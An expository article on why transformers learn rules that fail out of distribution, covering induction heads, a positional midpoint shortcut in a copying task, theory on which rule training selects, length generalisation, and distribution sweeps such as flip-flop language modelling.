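# How transformers learn rules that fail outside their training distribution

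## Transformers, copying and rules that agree on the training data

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, and nearly all current large language models are transformers. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input, until its predictions fit a large set of example sequences. More than one rule can fit the same examples, and the rule a transformer learns may give wrong answers when inputs vary in a way the examples did not. Researchers call an input *in-distribution* if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from one that differs in a stated way. Copying a token from earlier in the sequence is a useful task for studying OOD failure because it is simple enough that a person can write down both the intended rule and the rules a model might follow instead.

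### Tokens and attention

A transformer reads its input as tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word; in small experiments on copying, it is an arbitrary symbol. The model does next-token prediction, which means it uses the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$ to compute a probability for each possible $x_{L+1}$. A transformer can use the whole input for this, while the older n-gram models use only the last $n-1$ tokens. Because the resources they need grow exponentially with $n$, $n$ is usually two to four, according to *How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024).

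A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the sequence. At first, this vector encodes the token at that position and, in many designs, the position's number. Each layer then adds something to every vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. A standard layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position's vector separately.

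Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, set out the standard form of the computation. A head multiplies the vector $h_i$ at each position $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V h_i$. The weight that position $i$ places on position $j$ is then

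$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. This operation is the *softmax*, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The sum stops at position $i$ because a model that predicts the next token must not see it. Finally the head adds $W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$ to the vector at position $i$, with $W_O$ a fourth learned matrix. In the usual phrase, position $i$ "attends to" the positions on which it places most weight. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that the computation has two separable halves: queries and keys settle where information comes from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what information travels.

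### The induction mechanism

Induction is the rule "if the current token is A, and B came right after the previous A, predict B." *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a manual of hand-built transformer constructions, specifies this rule as a function on strings, independent of any network. Elhage and colleagues found attention heads that carry out the rule in trained two-layer transformers without MLPs, and named them induction heads.

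The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one before it and adds the identity of that earlier token to the vector at the current position. The vector at position $j$ then encodes the tokens at both $j$ and $j-1$. In the second layer, the induction head builds its query from the current token and its key at each position from the identity of the preceding token, so the query matches the key at any position that follows an earlier copy of the current token. The head attends there and copies the token at that position, which raises that token's probability as the next one. If the current token has not occurred before, the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special start token and contribute nothing.

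A single layer cannot do this efficiently, because its keys are computed directly from the input vectors, and the input vector at position $j$ normally contains no information about the token at $j-1$. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that solves the task.

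The mechanism works the same way whatever tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested it on a sequence of uniformly random tokens, repeated three times, which resembles no natural text, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argues that these heads account for much of a language model's ability to learn from its context. It also says that the rule works out of distribution as long as the early part of a sequence is representative of the later part. If A is followed by B in one paragraph and by C in the next, induction wrongly predicts B in the second paragraph.

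### Nine tokens and two rules

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies copying with a task where induction and another rule both fit the training data. Each sequence contains a trigger token t twice. The token right after the first t is the answer o, and the model must produce o when it reaches the second t. The remaining tokens are random fillers. In the training data, the number of fillers before the first t always equals the number between o and the second t. The first row below is a training sequence with three fillers in each gap.

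| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequence | c | h | m | **t** | **o** | r | g | p | **t** |
| Test sequence | c | **t** | **o** | h | m | r | g | p | **t** |

On the training sequence, an induction head matches the t at position 9 with the t at position 4 and copies the o at position 5. A model could instead use a *positional shortcut*, which computes (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and copies the token at that position without comparing any tokens. The two rules agree whenever the gaps are equal. With $\ell$ fillers on each side, the second trigger is at position $T = 2\ell + 3$ and the answer is at $\ell + 2$, which equals $(T+1)/2$. The shortcut therefore scores 100 per cent on the training data.

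The test sequence contains the same nine tokens, with the pair t, o moved two places to the left. One filler now comes before the first trigger and five come after o, so the second trigger is still at position 9. Induction copies o from position 3, while the shortcut copies the filler m from position 5.

These two rows illustrate most of the terms used to describe OOD failure, in which a model answers accurately on the training distribution and wrongly on a shifted one. A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution but not on the task as intended. The shortcut here relies on a *spurious feature*, a property of the input that predicts the answer in training but does not determine it. The token at the midpoint is always the answer in training, but only because the gaps are always equal. The test sequence is a *discriminating input*, one on which two candidate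 rules give different answers. The token m is the shortcut's *error signature*, the specific wrong answer that the rule predicts there. A signature is more informative than a drop in accuracy, because a damaged model might return any token, whereas a model that repeatedly returns the midpoint token on sequences with unequal gaps is almost certainly following the shortcut.

Kawata and colleagues counted how often their models gave the midpoint token and how often they gave the token at one fixed position. When the gaps in training range from three to eight fillers, a model may copy position 5 whatever the length of the input, because the answer is there in the shortest training sequences. In a 13-token input with two fillers before the first trigger, induction copies position 4, the midpoint shortcut copies position 7, and the fixed-position rule copies position 5, so a single input can distinguish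 all three. The counts are somewhat noisy because a random filler sometimes matches the answer. With 14 possible fillers, as in one of their set-ups, a model that followed the midpoint shortcut perfectly would still score about 7 per cent on the OOD test.

Nothing in the training data marks induction as the intended rule. If the designers had wanted the middle token, induction would be the shortcut, and a model that used it would fail the test sequence. The data also fit more than one version of induction. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) defines the position to copy as the one immediately after the rightmost earlier occurrence of the current token, while Wang and colleagues' formula gives equal weight to all earlier occurrences. The two definitions agree in the copying task because the trigger occurs only once before the end. On the sequence a b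 a c a, however, the first returns c, while the second splits its weight between b and c.

### Rules, algorithms and evidence from inside the model

A *rule*, as used so far, is the mapping from inputs to outputs that a model follows. An *algorithm* is the sequence of internal steps that computes those outputs, and different algorithms can follow the same rule. Elhage and colleagues point to a second algorithm for induction, which models can use if they keep position information in the residual stream. On the test sequence, a first-layer head at position 9 would attend to the earlier t and copy its position number, 2. A second-layer head would add one to that number and attend to position 3. The output would be o, as with a previous-token head, and the two algorithms would also agree on every other input.

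No set of inputs and outputs can distinguish these rules if the model carries out each one exactly. Finding an induction head doesn't distinguish them either. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on repeated random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and it raises that token's probability. A head that works from position numbers also meets this definition.

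Evidence from inside the model can show which rule it uses, and researchers usually get that evidence by intervening on the model's computation. *Ablation* replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, often zero, to test what the model loses without it. *Activation patching* replaces an internal value with the one the model computed on another input, to test how the output changes. Suppose an experimenter runs the test sequence but, after the first layer, overwrites the vector at position 9 with the vector from position 9 of the training sequence. If the model uses position numbers, the new vector contains a 4 instead of a 2, so the second-layer head attends to position 5 and the output changes from o to m. If the model uses a previous-token head, the old and new vectors are alike because both encode a t preceded by a p, so the output stays o.

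Barez and colleagues write that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one relying on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. This conflates two cases. Models that agree only on the tested inputs may follow different rules, and an input on which those rules disagree will expose the brittle one. If the models agree on every possible input, neither is more brittle than the other, and they differ only in their algorithms.

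Researchers often present findings about a model's internals as a *circuit*, a subset of its components and connections that they propose produces a behaviour. The previous-token head, the induction head and the connection between them form one circuit. *Faithfulness* is how closely a circuit, or any other explanation, reproduces what the full model does, including its mistakes. In one large group of studies that Barez and colleagues describe, a circuit counts as successful if it recovers the model's performance on a chosen dataset, but a circuit can pass this test and still differ from the model on other inputs. When Kawata and colleagues trained a model with every gap fixed at three fillers, its attention weights contained a strong link from position 9 to position 5 and a weaker component that matched triggers. A circuit with only the matching component should return o on every training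 sequence, exactly as the full model does. On the test sequence, the circuit would still return o, but the full model would return m if the positional link dominates.

### Three causes of failure

Following the wrong rule is only one possible cause of an OOD error, so the error alone is not enough to identify it. The midpoint shortcut is an example of this cause. The model applies the rule it learned accurately, its errors follow a recognizable pattern, and nothing in the training data would correct the rule.

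A model may also follow the right rule imprecisely. Softmax weights are never exactly zero or one, so a head always mixes a little of every position into what it copies. In the two-layer construction that Wang and colleagues analyse, the first-layer head's score falls by $p$ with each step back from the preceding token. In a long sequence, the preceding token receives $1 - e^{-p}$ of the weight, which is 63 per cent when $p = 1$ and over 99 per cent when $p = 5$. Their bound on the construction's error shrinks in proportion to $e^{-p}$.

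The second layer can blur in a different way. Suppose the matching position scores 5 points above every other position. It receives 95 per cent of the attention weight against eight others, but only 13 per cent against a thousand. A head that copies cleanly on short training sequences can therefore become unreliable on long ones, even though its rule has not changed, because other components of the model may outweigh its diluted output. The error bound of Wang and colleagues does not grow with sequence length, but it does not rule out this dilution. The target they approximate is itself a softmax average, so dilution counts as part of the target and not as error.

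The remaining cause is an input that uses parameters training never adjusted. Many transformers keep a table of position embeddings, with a separate learned vector for each position. If no training sequence reaches position 15, vector 15 keeps its initial values, and if those were random, the model adds a random vector to a computation that may otherwise be sound. The one-layer model that Kawata and colleagues analyse gives each position its own slot and starts every weight at zero, so a slot that no training sequence fills stays at zero. "Copy position $(T+1)/2$" describes what this model does on the training lengths, but the model does not compute the division. It has a separate link for each length it met in training, such as 9 to 5 and 11 to 6, so there is no link for the shortcut to use on longer sequences. Other designs compute position information from a formula. The models of Elhage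 and colleagues used sinusoidal functions, which supply a vector for any position, but training has not shaped how the heads respond to positions beyond the training range.

A low score on longer sequences is hard to interpret because all three causes can contribute to it. Kawata and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the total length within the training range and moving only the first trigger. In the nine-token case, every position from 1 to 9 has trained parameters, even if a trigger never appeared at position 2 in training, and there are no extra positions to dilute the softmax. If the model still returns m, a wrong rule is by far the most likely explanation. Whether training produces that rule depends on how varied the gaps in the training data are, and Kawata and colleagues prove where the change occurs for their simplified model.

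## Proofs about which rule training selects

Kawata and colleagues prove that the mix of gap lengths in the training data determines whether their simplified transformer copies by induction or by position. Their data follow the pattern of the nine-token example. For each sequence, they draw a trigger at random from $K$ possible triggers, draw the answer and the fillers from the rest of a vocabulary of $N$ symbols, and give both gaps the same length $\ell$, chosen with probability $q_\ell$. They count the trained model as generalising OOD only if it returns the right answer for every pair of gap lengths, equal or not, that fits into the maximum context.

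The model is a single attention layer. The input vector $x_i$ at position $i$ has three blocks, which encode the position number, the current token and the previous token. A single key-query matrix $W$ replaces the separate matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is $x_j^\top W x_i$. A value matrix maps the attended vectors to a score for each symbol in the vocabulary.

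### One gradient step and two terms

Gradient descent changes a network's parameters in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts the training data. Kawata and colleagues start both matrices at zero, take one large step on the value matrix and one on the key-query matrix, and stop. At the start, the model gives each of the $T$ positions an attention weight of $1/T$. This even average depends on which symbols are present but very little on their order, so the value matrix mainly learns that the answer occurs somewhere in the sequence. After the value matrix's step, attending to a non-trigger symbol raises the probability that the model outputs that symbol.

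The step on the key-query matrix then raises the scores of positions that contain the answer. There are two of them: position $\ell+2$, where the answer stands, and position $\ell+3$, whose previous-token block also encodes it. The step links the features of these positions to the features of the second trigger, which is the position that attends. With one trigger t and one gap length, and without some cross terms that Kawata and colleagues drop for clarity, the result is

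$$W \;\propto\; \frac{1}{T}\Big[\underbrace{(p_{\ell+2}+p_{\ell+3})\,p_T^\top}_{\text{positional term}} \;+\; \underbrace{e'_t\,e_t^\top}_{\text{induction term}}\Big]$$

where $p_i$ marks position $i$, $e_t$ marks t as the current token and $e'_t$ marks t as the previous token. The positional term sends attention from position $T$ to positions $\ell+2$ and $\ell+3$, whatever tokens stand there. The induction term sends attention from a t to any token that follows a t. Both carry the factor $1/T$ because each position starts with that share of the attention, so in a longer sequence a change to one score has less effect on the loss.

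Varied gaps weaken only the positional term. Each gap length has its own positional link, such as 9 to 5 for a gap of 3, that grows only from sequences with that gap and reaches strength $q_\ell/T$. Every sequence that contains t strengthens the same induction link, whatever its gap. Extra triggers weaken only the induction term, because they split it into $K$ separate links, each with $1/K$ of the strength, while all triggers share the positional links.

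An example with two triggers shows how the balance changes. If every gap is 3, the positional link from 9 to 5 has strength 1/9, or 0.111, and each induction link has half that, 0.056. If gaps range evenly from 3 to 8, the positional link has a sixth of that strength, 0.019, while each induction link has half the average of 1/9, 1/11 and so on up to 1/19, which is 0.038. The positional score is therefore twice the induction score in the first case and about half of it in the second. Because the step is large and the softmax exponentiates scores, the higher score gets nearly all the attention.

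### The max-sum ratio

Kawata and colleagues summarise this balance in the *max-sum ratio*

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

which compares the strongest positional link with the sum that feeds the induction term. It uses $1/\ell$ in place of $1/T$, which alters the ratio only by a constant factor. Their theorem has two thresholds, both of order $1/K$. If $R$ is below the lower threshold, the trained model generalises OOD. If $R$ is above the upper one, there are OOD sequences on which the model fails. Between the thresholds the theorem is silent.

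For a fixed gap of 3, the maximum and the sum are equal, so $R = 1$. For gaps spread evenly from 3 to 8, $R$ is 1/3 divided by (1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/8), or about 0.27. The table compares these with other distributions. Its last column gives the mean squared gap, which Kawata and colleagues use to measure compute because the number of operations a transformer performs on a sequence grows with the square of the sequence's length.

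| Gap lengths | Probabilities | $R$ | Mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 1 | 1.00 | 9 |
| 3 to 8 | equal | 0.27 | 33 |
| 9 to 14 | equal | 0.21 | 135 |
| 1 to 31 | equal | 0.25 | 336 |
| 1 to 4 | equal | 0.48 | 7.5 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 | 10 |

Moving six gap lengths from 3–8 to 9–14 lowers $R$ although the range is no wider, because the values of $1/\ell$ are closer together. For the same reason, $R$ is harder to lower when the range begins at 1. The gap of 1 dominates the sum, so with equal probabilities the longest gap must grow exponentially with $K$ to bring $R$ down to $1/K$.

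The distribution that satisfies $R \le 1/K$ with the least compute gives the gap lengths 1 to $K$ probabilities proportional to their length. With four triggers, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so every $q_\ell/\ell$ equals 0.1 and $R = 0.25$. This calculation treats $1/K$ as the exact threshold, but the theorem gives the threshold only up to a constant. The proof also assumes gaps of at least 4, and three of the four gap lengths here are shorter. The general result that longer gaps should get more weight is therefore better supported than the exact probabilities.

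The theorem proves a stronger result for success than for failure. Success means a right answer on every OOD sequence, but Kawata and colleagues prove failure only for sequences whose fillers are all the same symbol. On these, the model attends to the midpoint and returns that symbol. With the constants in their proof, this argument works only for more than 35 triggers, and one of their set-ups has two. The theorem shows how the threshold scales with $K$, but experiments are needed to locate it for small $K$.

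### Tests on trained models

Kawata and colleagues trained the one-layer model with minimum and maximum gaps from 3 to 15, using 8,192 sequences each time. They tested each trained model on 1,024 sequences with unequal gaps. For a given minimum, OOD accuracy tended to rise with the maximum gap. With more triggers, models needed a larger maximum gap to succeed, as the theory predicts.

These runs add evidence beyond the proof because they fall outside its conditions. The proof requires the sequence length to be much smaller than the vocabulary size, but the set-up with two triggers had 16 symbols and sequences of 9 to 19 tokens. A second theorem, for finite data, requires the number of training sequences to grow as $N^5$, which is about a million for 16 symbols before other factors, but the transition appeared with far fewer.

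The errors also matched the predicted signatures. Models returned the midpoint token most often when the minimum and maximum gaps were close together, and less often as the maximum rose. The other signature, copying from one fixed position, comes from a cross term that the formula above omits. This term links the trigger token itself to the positions where answers appeared in training. The link is strongest for the shortest gap and weakens as the number of triggers grows. Models also made this copying error less often as the maximum gap rose.

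Kawata and colleagues then trained a more ordinary transformer, with three layers, MLPs and separate query and key matrices. They used AdamW, a standard algorithm that takes many small steps, and left the previous token out of the input vectors. The data had 32 symbols, one trigger, minimum gaps from 4 to 20 and maximum gaps up to 40. More varied gaps again raised OOD accuracy and reduced positional errors, but the transition was less sharp.

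This supports the direction of the effect more than the formula. With one trigger, the positional term in the simplified comparison can at most equal the induction term, because $R$ cannot exceed 1, so the comparison does not explain clear positional errors. Kawata and colleagues also stopped training once in-distribution accuracy passed 90 per cent, and longer training might have changed the rule. Both architectures use absolute position numbers, and Kawata and colleagues leave open which shortcuts arise when a model encodes the distance between tokens instead.

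### Why one layer needs help

Kawata and colleagues put the previous token into each input vector, a step that the first layer of an induction circuit would normally perform. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* proves why a one-layer model needs this. A single layer with $h$ heads and vectors of $m$ numbers, each stored with $p$ bits of precision, can solve induction on every sequence of $n$ tokens only if $hmp$ is at least proportional to $n$. Two layers need only a constant number of heads, vectors of constant size and about $\log n$ bits of precision per number.

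In the argument, Alice has $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and Bob has an index $i$ and wants to know $f_i$. Alice does not know $i$, so a message that always lets Bob recover $f_i$ must contain at least $k$ bits. They build the sequence $e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 \dots e_k f_k\,?$, in which Bob sets $e_i$ to "?" and every other $e$ to 0. Induction on the final "?" then returns $f_i$. In a one-layer transformer, the output at the last position depends on a weighted average of vectors, each computed from one token and its position. Alice can therefore add up the contribution of her own tokens without knowing Bob's and send him the total, which takes roughly $hmp$ bits. If the transformer performed induction correctly with $hmp$ much smaller than $k$, Bob would learn $f_i$ from a message of fewer than $k$ bits, which is impossible.

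The argument does not work for the input vectors that Kawata and colleagues use, because the vector at each $f_i$ would also contain Bob's $e_i$. The bound is also weak for short sequences. A layer with 8 heads, vectors of 512 numbers and 16 bits of precision has $hmp = 65{,}536$, so the bound does not rule out one-layer induction on nine tokens.

The one-layer limit does not hold for two-layer transformers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that they can represent induction heads that match the last $k$ tokens instead of just one, for any $k$. Both results are about what weights can express, and a model that can express induction may still learn a positional rule.

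### More data and more varied data

In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) find a similar switch that depends on the amount of data instead of its variety. They study one attention layer that learns to imitate a target layer on inputs of two tokens. A share $\omega$ of the target's attention pattern depends only on position, and the rest, which they call semantic attention, depends on the tokens' content. They let the number of training examples and the length of the token vectors grow together at a fixed ratio $\alpha$, and calculate which weights give the lowest training loss.

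For a sizeable range of $\omega$, the best-fitting weights rely on position below a critical ratio and on content above it. The critical ratio rises with $\omega$, because a more positional target makes the semantic part harder to detect. In the paper's main example, a linear layer that can use only positions predicts better than attention below the critical ratio. Attention overtakes the linear layer either at the critical ratio or at a higher one.

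The positional solution here makes errors on the training distribution, so enough examples show that it is wrong. More examples of the same kind would not show this for the midpoint shortcut in the copying task, because that shortcut makes no errors on its training distribution. The main theorem of Kawata and colleagues assumes infinite data, and training still selects the shortcut when $R$ is high.

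Cui and colleagues also analyse where the minima of the loss lie, not how training reaches them. They reached the semantic minimum by starting gradient descent at the target's weights, which are unavailable in ordinary training. From random starting weights, their runs ended in either minimum or got stuck in a different one.

### Shallow solutions to sequential problems

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "shortcut" in a different sense. An automaton is a machine with a finite set of states in which each input symbol moves the machine to its next state. A parity counter, for example, has two states and switches whenever it reads a 1. The obvious way to follow an automaton through $T$ symbols takes $T$ sequential steps. Liu and colleagues call a network a shortcut if it computes the same states with far fewer than $T$ layers. Such a network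 is right on every input of length $T$, so it follows the intended rule by a different algorithm.

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a transformer can simulate any automaton on an input of $T$ symbols with a number of layers that grows only as $\log T$. Each symbol acts as a function from states to states, and a layer can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, so 1,024 symbols need about ten layers. For a large class of automata, the depth need not grow with $T$. Parity takes one layer, in which attention counts the 1s and the MLP maps the count to odd or even. Two layers are enough to track a walker on a line of cells with a wall at each end. For the remaining automata, constant depth is impossible unless two classes of computational problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are equal, which theorists doubt.

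In experiments on many automata, ordinary training found accurate shallow solutions, but these generalised poorly to other input distributions, including unseen lengths. The proofs don't imply failures at the training length, because an exact simulation is correct on every input of that length. A network that fails on new inputs of that length has therefore learned something that matches the automaton only on typical training inputs. The parity construction suggests how this could happen, because its MLP has to alternate between odd and even at every possible count, but training shapes it only at the counts that occur. Liu and colleagues got transformers to learn a step-by-step solution by training them to write out intermediate states, with a bias towards recent tokens.

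### Guarantees for longer inputs

A model shows *length generalisation* if it gives right answers on inputs longer than any in training. The best-known account is the RASP-L conjecture, proposed by Zhou and colleagues, which says that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Huang and colleagues proved a version of this conjecture using C-RASP, a related language built around counting. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich and colleagues, 2025) gives a different condition, that each prediction should depend on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens.

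According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the C-RASP guarantee assumes an ideal learner. This learner picks a transformer that fits the training data perfectly from a restricted class with finite precision, under a penalty that favours simple models. If C-RASP can express the task, the learner settles on a single algorithm as the training lengths grow. The guarantee covers transformers without position encodings, and also those with absolute position encodings if some positional operations are added.

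Trained models follow the predicted boundary well. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained models on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages that C-RASP can express and fell with length for languages it cannot, and this pattern held across random seeds.

The theory is weaker on how many training inputs a transformer needs and how long they must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the most predictive account available, but notes that it bounds neither. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute a general bound on length, even for C-RASP programs with two layers. For fixed-precision transformers, a computable bound exists, but it is exponential, and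 they prove that it cannot be much improved.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) adds a guarantee that covers the number and length of training strings together. Its subtitle, "A Few Long Strings can Beat Many Short Ones", is similar to the finding that longer gaps lower $R$, but the reasons differ. The guarantee again assumes an ideal learner, and its constants are too large to give realistic numbers at full precision.

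Length generalisation would not rule out the midpoint shortcut. If the two gaps are equal at every length, a model that computed $(T+1)/2$ would be right on sequences of any length, but it would fail when the gaps differed.

### From one step to full training

Of the simplifications in Kawata and colleagues, the single gradient step matters most for real models. Both terms of the key-query matrix come from the same gradient, computed before the model can predict anything, so neither term affects the other's growth. The two terms can interact when training runs for more steps.

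*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) analyses such an interaction between induction and memorised associations. Once a model has memorised the usual partner of a common token, its loss is near zero wherever the context contains that pair, so those sequences contribute almost nothing to training the induction circuit. The circuit still learns from rare tokens and from common tokens with an unusual partner. If 10 per cent of queries are rare and 10 per cent of the rest have an unusual partner, 19 per cent of the data remain useful. By the same reasoning, if equal gaps let a midpoint shortcut predict every answer, the induction circuit would have no exceptions to learn from, and an early lead for the shortcut could become permanent.

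If the rule a model learns first leaves errors, training can later favour another. Wang and colleagues analyse a two-layer transformer whose target combines a 4-gram rule, which uses only the last three tokens, with copying from earlier context. The model learns part of the 4-gram rule, plateaus, and then abruptly forms an induction head, because the 4-gram rule cannot fit the whole target. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports an equally abrupt change over full training runs. The models ended up memorising below a critical level of data diversity and switched to a solution with an induction head above it.

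Even a complete theory of the data might not determine which rule a model learns. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* reports that three-layer transformers trained on a copying task of this kind reached three different solutions. A proof about a simplified model therefore cannot establish which rule a particular trained transformer follows, but it can give a prediction precise enough to test. The main pattern in the experiments of Kawata and colleagues was that OOD accuracy was higher when the maximum gap was larger, which would also follow from the simpler idea that a wider range of gaps helps. Varying the proportions of the gaps while keeping their range fixed would test $R$ more specifically. $R$ is 0.48 when gaps of 1 to 4 are equally common, and 0.25 when their probabilities rise from 0.1 to 0.4. If models trained on the second mixture were better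 at unequal gaps, the range could not be the reason, because it is the same in both mixtures.

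## Distribution sweeps on small models trained from scratch

A *distribution sweep* is a series of tests in which an experimenter varies one property of the input distribution step by step and holds the others fixed. Training models on two mixtures of gap lengths with the same range but different proportions would be a small sweep. A sweep over training data, such as Kawata and colleagues' grid of minimum and maximum gaps, shows what leads training to one rule or another. A sweep over test inputs shows which rule a trained model follows. Small models trained from scratch suit both kinds because the experimenter generates all the training data and can state exactly how a test input differs from it.

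### Designing a sweep

The experimenter first lists the rules that fit all or much of the training data. For the copying task with gaps of three to eight fillers, these include induction, the midpoint shortcut and copying from position 5. The experimenter then finds a property of the input for which these rules give different answers. Suppose every test sequence has 13 tokens and ends with the second trigger, and the number $k$ of fillers before the first trigger varies from 0 to 10. The answer is then at position $k+2$. Induction is right at every $k$. The midpoint shortcut always copies position 7, so it is right only at $k=5$, and the fixed-position rule is right only at $k=3$.

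Averaged over the eleven values of $k$, both shortcuts score about 9 per cent, apart from chance matches, so the average cannot distinguish them. Accuracy plotted against $k$ can, because the two rules peak at different values of $k$. The experimenter can also tell them apart by counting how often the model's wrong answers are the token at position 7 or the token at position 5.

This sweep keeps the total length constant, so the gap after the answer shrinks as the gap before the trigger grows, and its results can't show which gap matters. Letting the length grow would separate the two gaps, but dilution and untrained positions could then also cause errors.

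### How many test sequences are enough

A measured error rate is an estimate from a finite sample. If a model errs with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent test sequences, the 95 per cent margin around the measured rate is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 sequences and an error rate of 1 per cent, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. A sweep with 1,000 sequences at each step therefore cannot distinguish an error rate of 1 per cent from one of 1.5 per cent.

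The formula is useless when the model makes no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true error rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no errors in $n$ sequences is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$, which drops to 5 per cent when $pn = 3$. Zero errors in $n$ sequences therefore gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about $3/n$ on the error rate. A perfect score on 1,000 sequences is compatible with an error rate of 0.3 per cent, and a bound of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 error-free sequences.

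These margins apply to one trained model. A second model with the same design and data but a different random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, may follow another rule. Testing the first model on more sequences can't reveal this. It requires repeated training, which takes a lot of compute. Even if ten out of ten training runs succeed, the true failure rate among runs could be as high as 26 per cent.

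### When the right rule is diluted

A sweep can also separate a wrong rule from a right rule that the model carries out imprecisely. Take a head that scores the correct token 6 points above each of $n$ equal distractors. The softmax gives the correct token a weight of

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6+n}$$

which is 0.89 at $n=50$, 0.45 at $n=500$ and 0.07 at $n=5{,}000$. The weight declines smoothly and passes one half at $n = e^6$, or about 403. Each further point in the score moves this crossing out by a factor of about 2.7.

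The midpoint shortcut produces a different accuracy curve from a diluted head. Its accuracy collapses as soon as the gaps differ, whether by two fillers or eight, and would do so in a sequence of ten tokens or a thousand. When it fails, it returns a token from one predictable position, whereas a diluted head's errors depend on what the distractors contain.

A model that gives the correct token a weight of only 0.45 can still be right almost every time. Suppose every token carries a bit, 0 or 1, and the model outputs whichever bit receives more attention in total. With 500 distractors, the model outputs the wrong bit only if more than 90 per cent of them carry it, which practically never happens when the bits are random. An experimenter can therefore test for dilution by fixing $n$ and varying the share of distractors with the wrong bit. If errors appear only near the top of that range, dilution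 is the likely cause.

### Flip-flop language modelling

The best-known sweep of this kind comes from *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023), in which transformers must remember one bit. Each sequence has 512 symbols and alternates between an instruction and a bit. The instructions are write (w), ignore (i) and read (r). After each read, the model must produce the bit that followed the most recent write, so the answer after "w 1 i 0 w 0 i 1 r" is 0.

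In training, 80 per cent of instructions were ignores, 10 per cent were writes and 10 per cent were reads. Liu and colleagues then ran a sparse test with 98 per cent ignores and a dense test with 10 per cent, keeping writes and reads equally common in both. Every sequence in either test could also have occurred in training, but some were extremely unlikely to. For a read late enough in a training sequence, the probability that none of the previous 100 instructions is a write is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. In the sparse test, it is 37 per cent. A standard training run covered 160,000 sequences with over four million reads, which implies that only about 70 of those reads came more than 100 instructions after the last write.

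Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers, with at least 25 random seeds for each choice they examined. They used 500 seeds for their baseline, a model with six layers and 19 million parameters. Apart from a few runs that did not converge, the models made no errors on 26,508 reads from the training distribution. On the shifted tests, most made sporadic errors, at rates that varied widely between seeds and between points in the same run. An LSTM with 133,000 parameters, trained for a twentieth as many steps, made no errors in any of 100 runs. LSTMs are an older kind of network that updates a fixed-size memory one symbol at a time.

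The sparse test set was large enough to measure very rare errors, with 353,875 reads from 100,000 sequences. The dense test set had almost as many reads, 345,781, but they came from only 3,000 sequences. If the reads were independent, a perfect score on the dense test would put the error rate below about 1 in 115,000 reads. But reads in the same sequence often depend on the same write, so it would be safer to conclude that fewer than 1 in 1,000 sequences contain an error.

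The cause of these failures is less clear. Relying on only the last few tokens would not explain them, because a model that did so would handle dense sequences easily but guess on most sparse reads, and the trained models answered most sparse reads correctly. Liu and colleagues prove that attention dilution is unavoidable if attention scores stay within fixed limits as the sequence grows. They also note that dilution may be harmless, because the value matrix can discard what the head collects from ignored bits. Only other writes would then compete with the latest one, and dense sequences contain the most writes.

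Dilution cannot be the whole explanation, because errors persisted even with a training penalty that pushed each head towards a single position. Some of the sharpened heads concentrated their attention on the wrong write. A proof for a simplified one-layer model shows that position information can cause this error unless the weights satisfy an exact condition.

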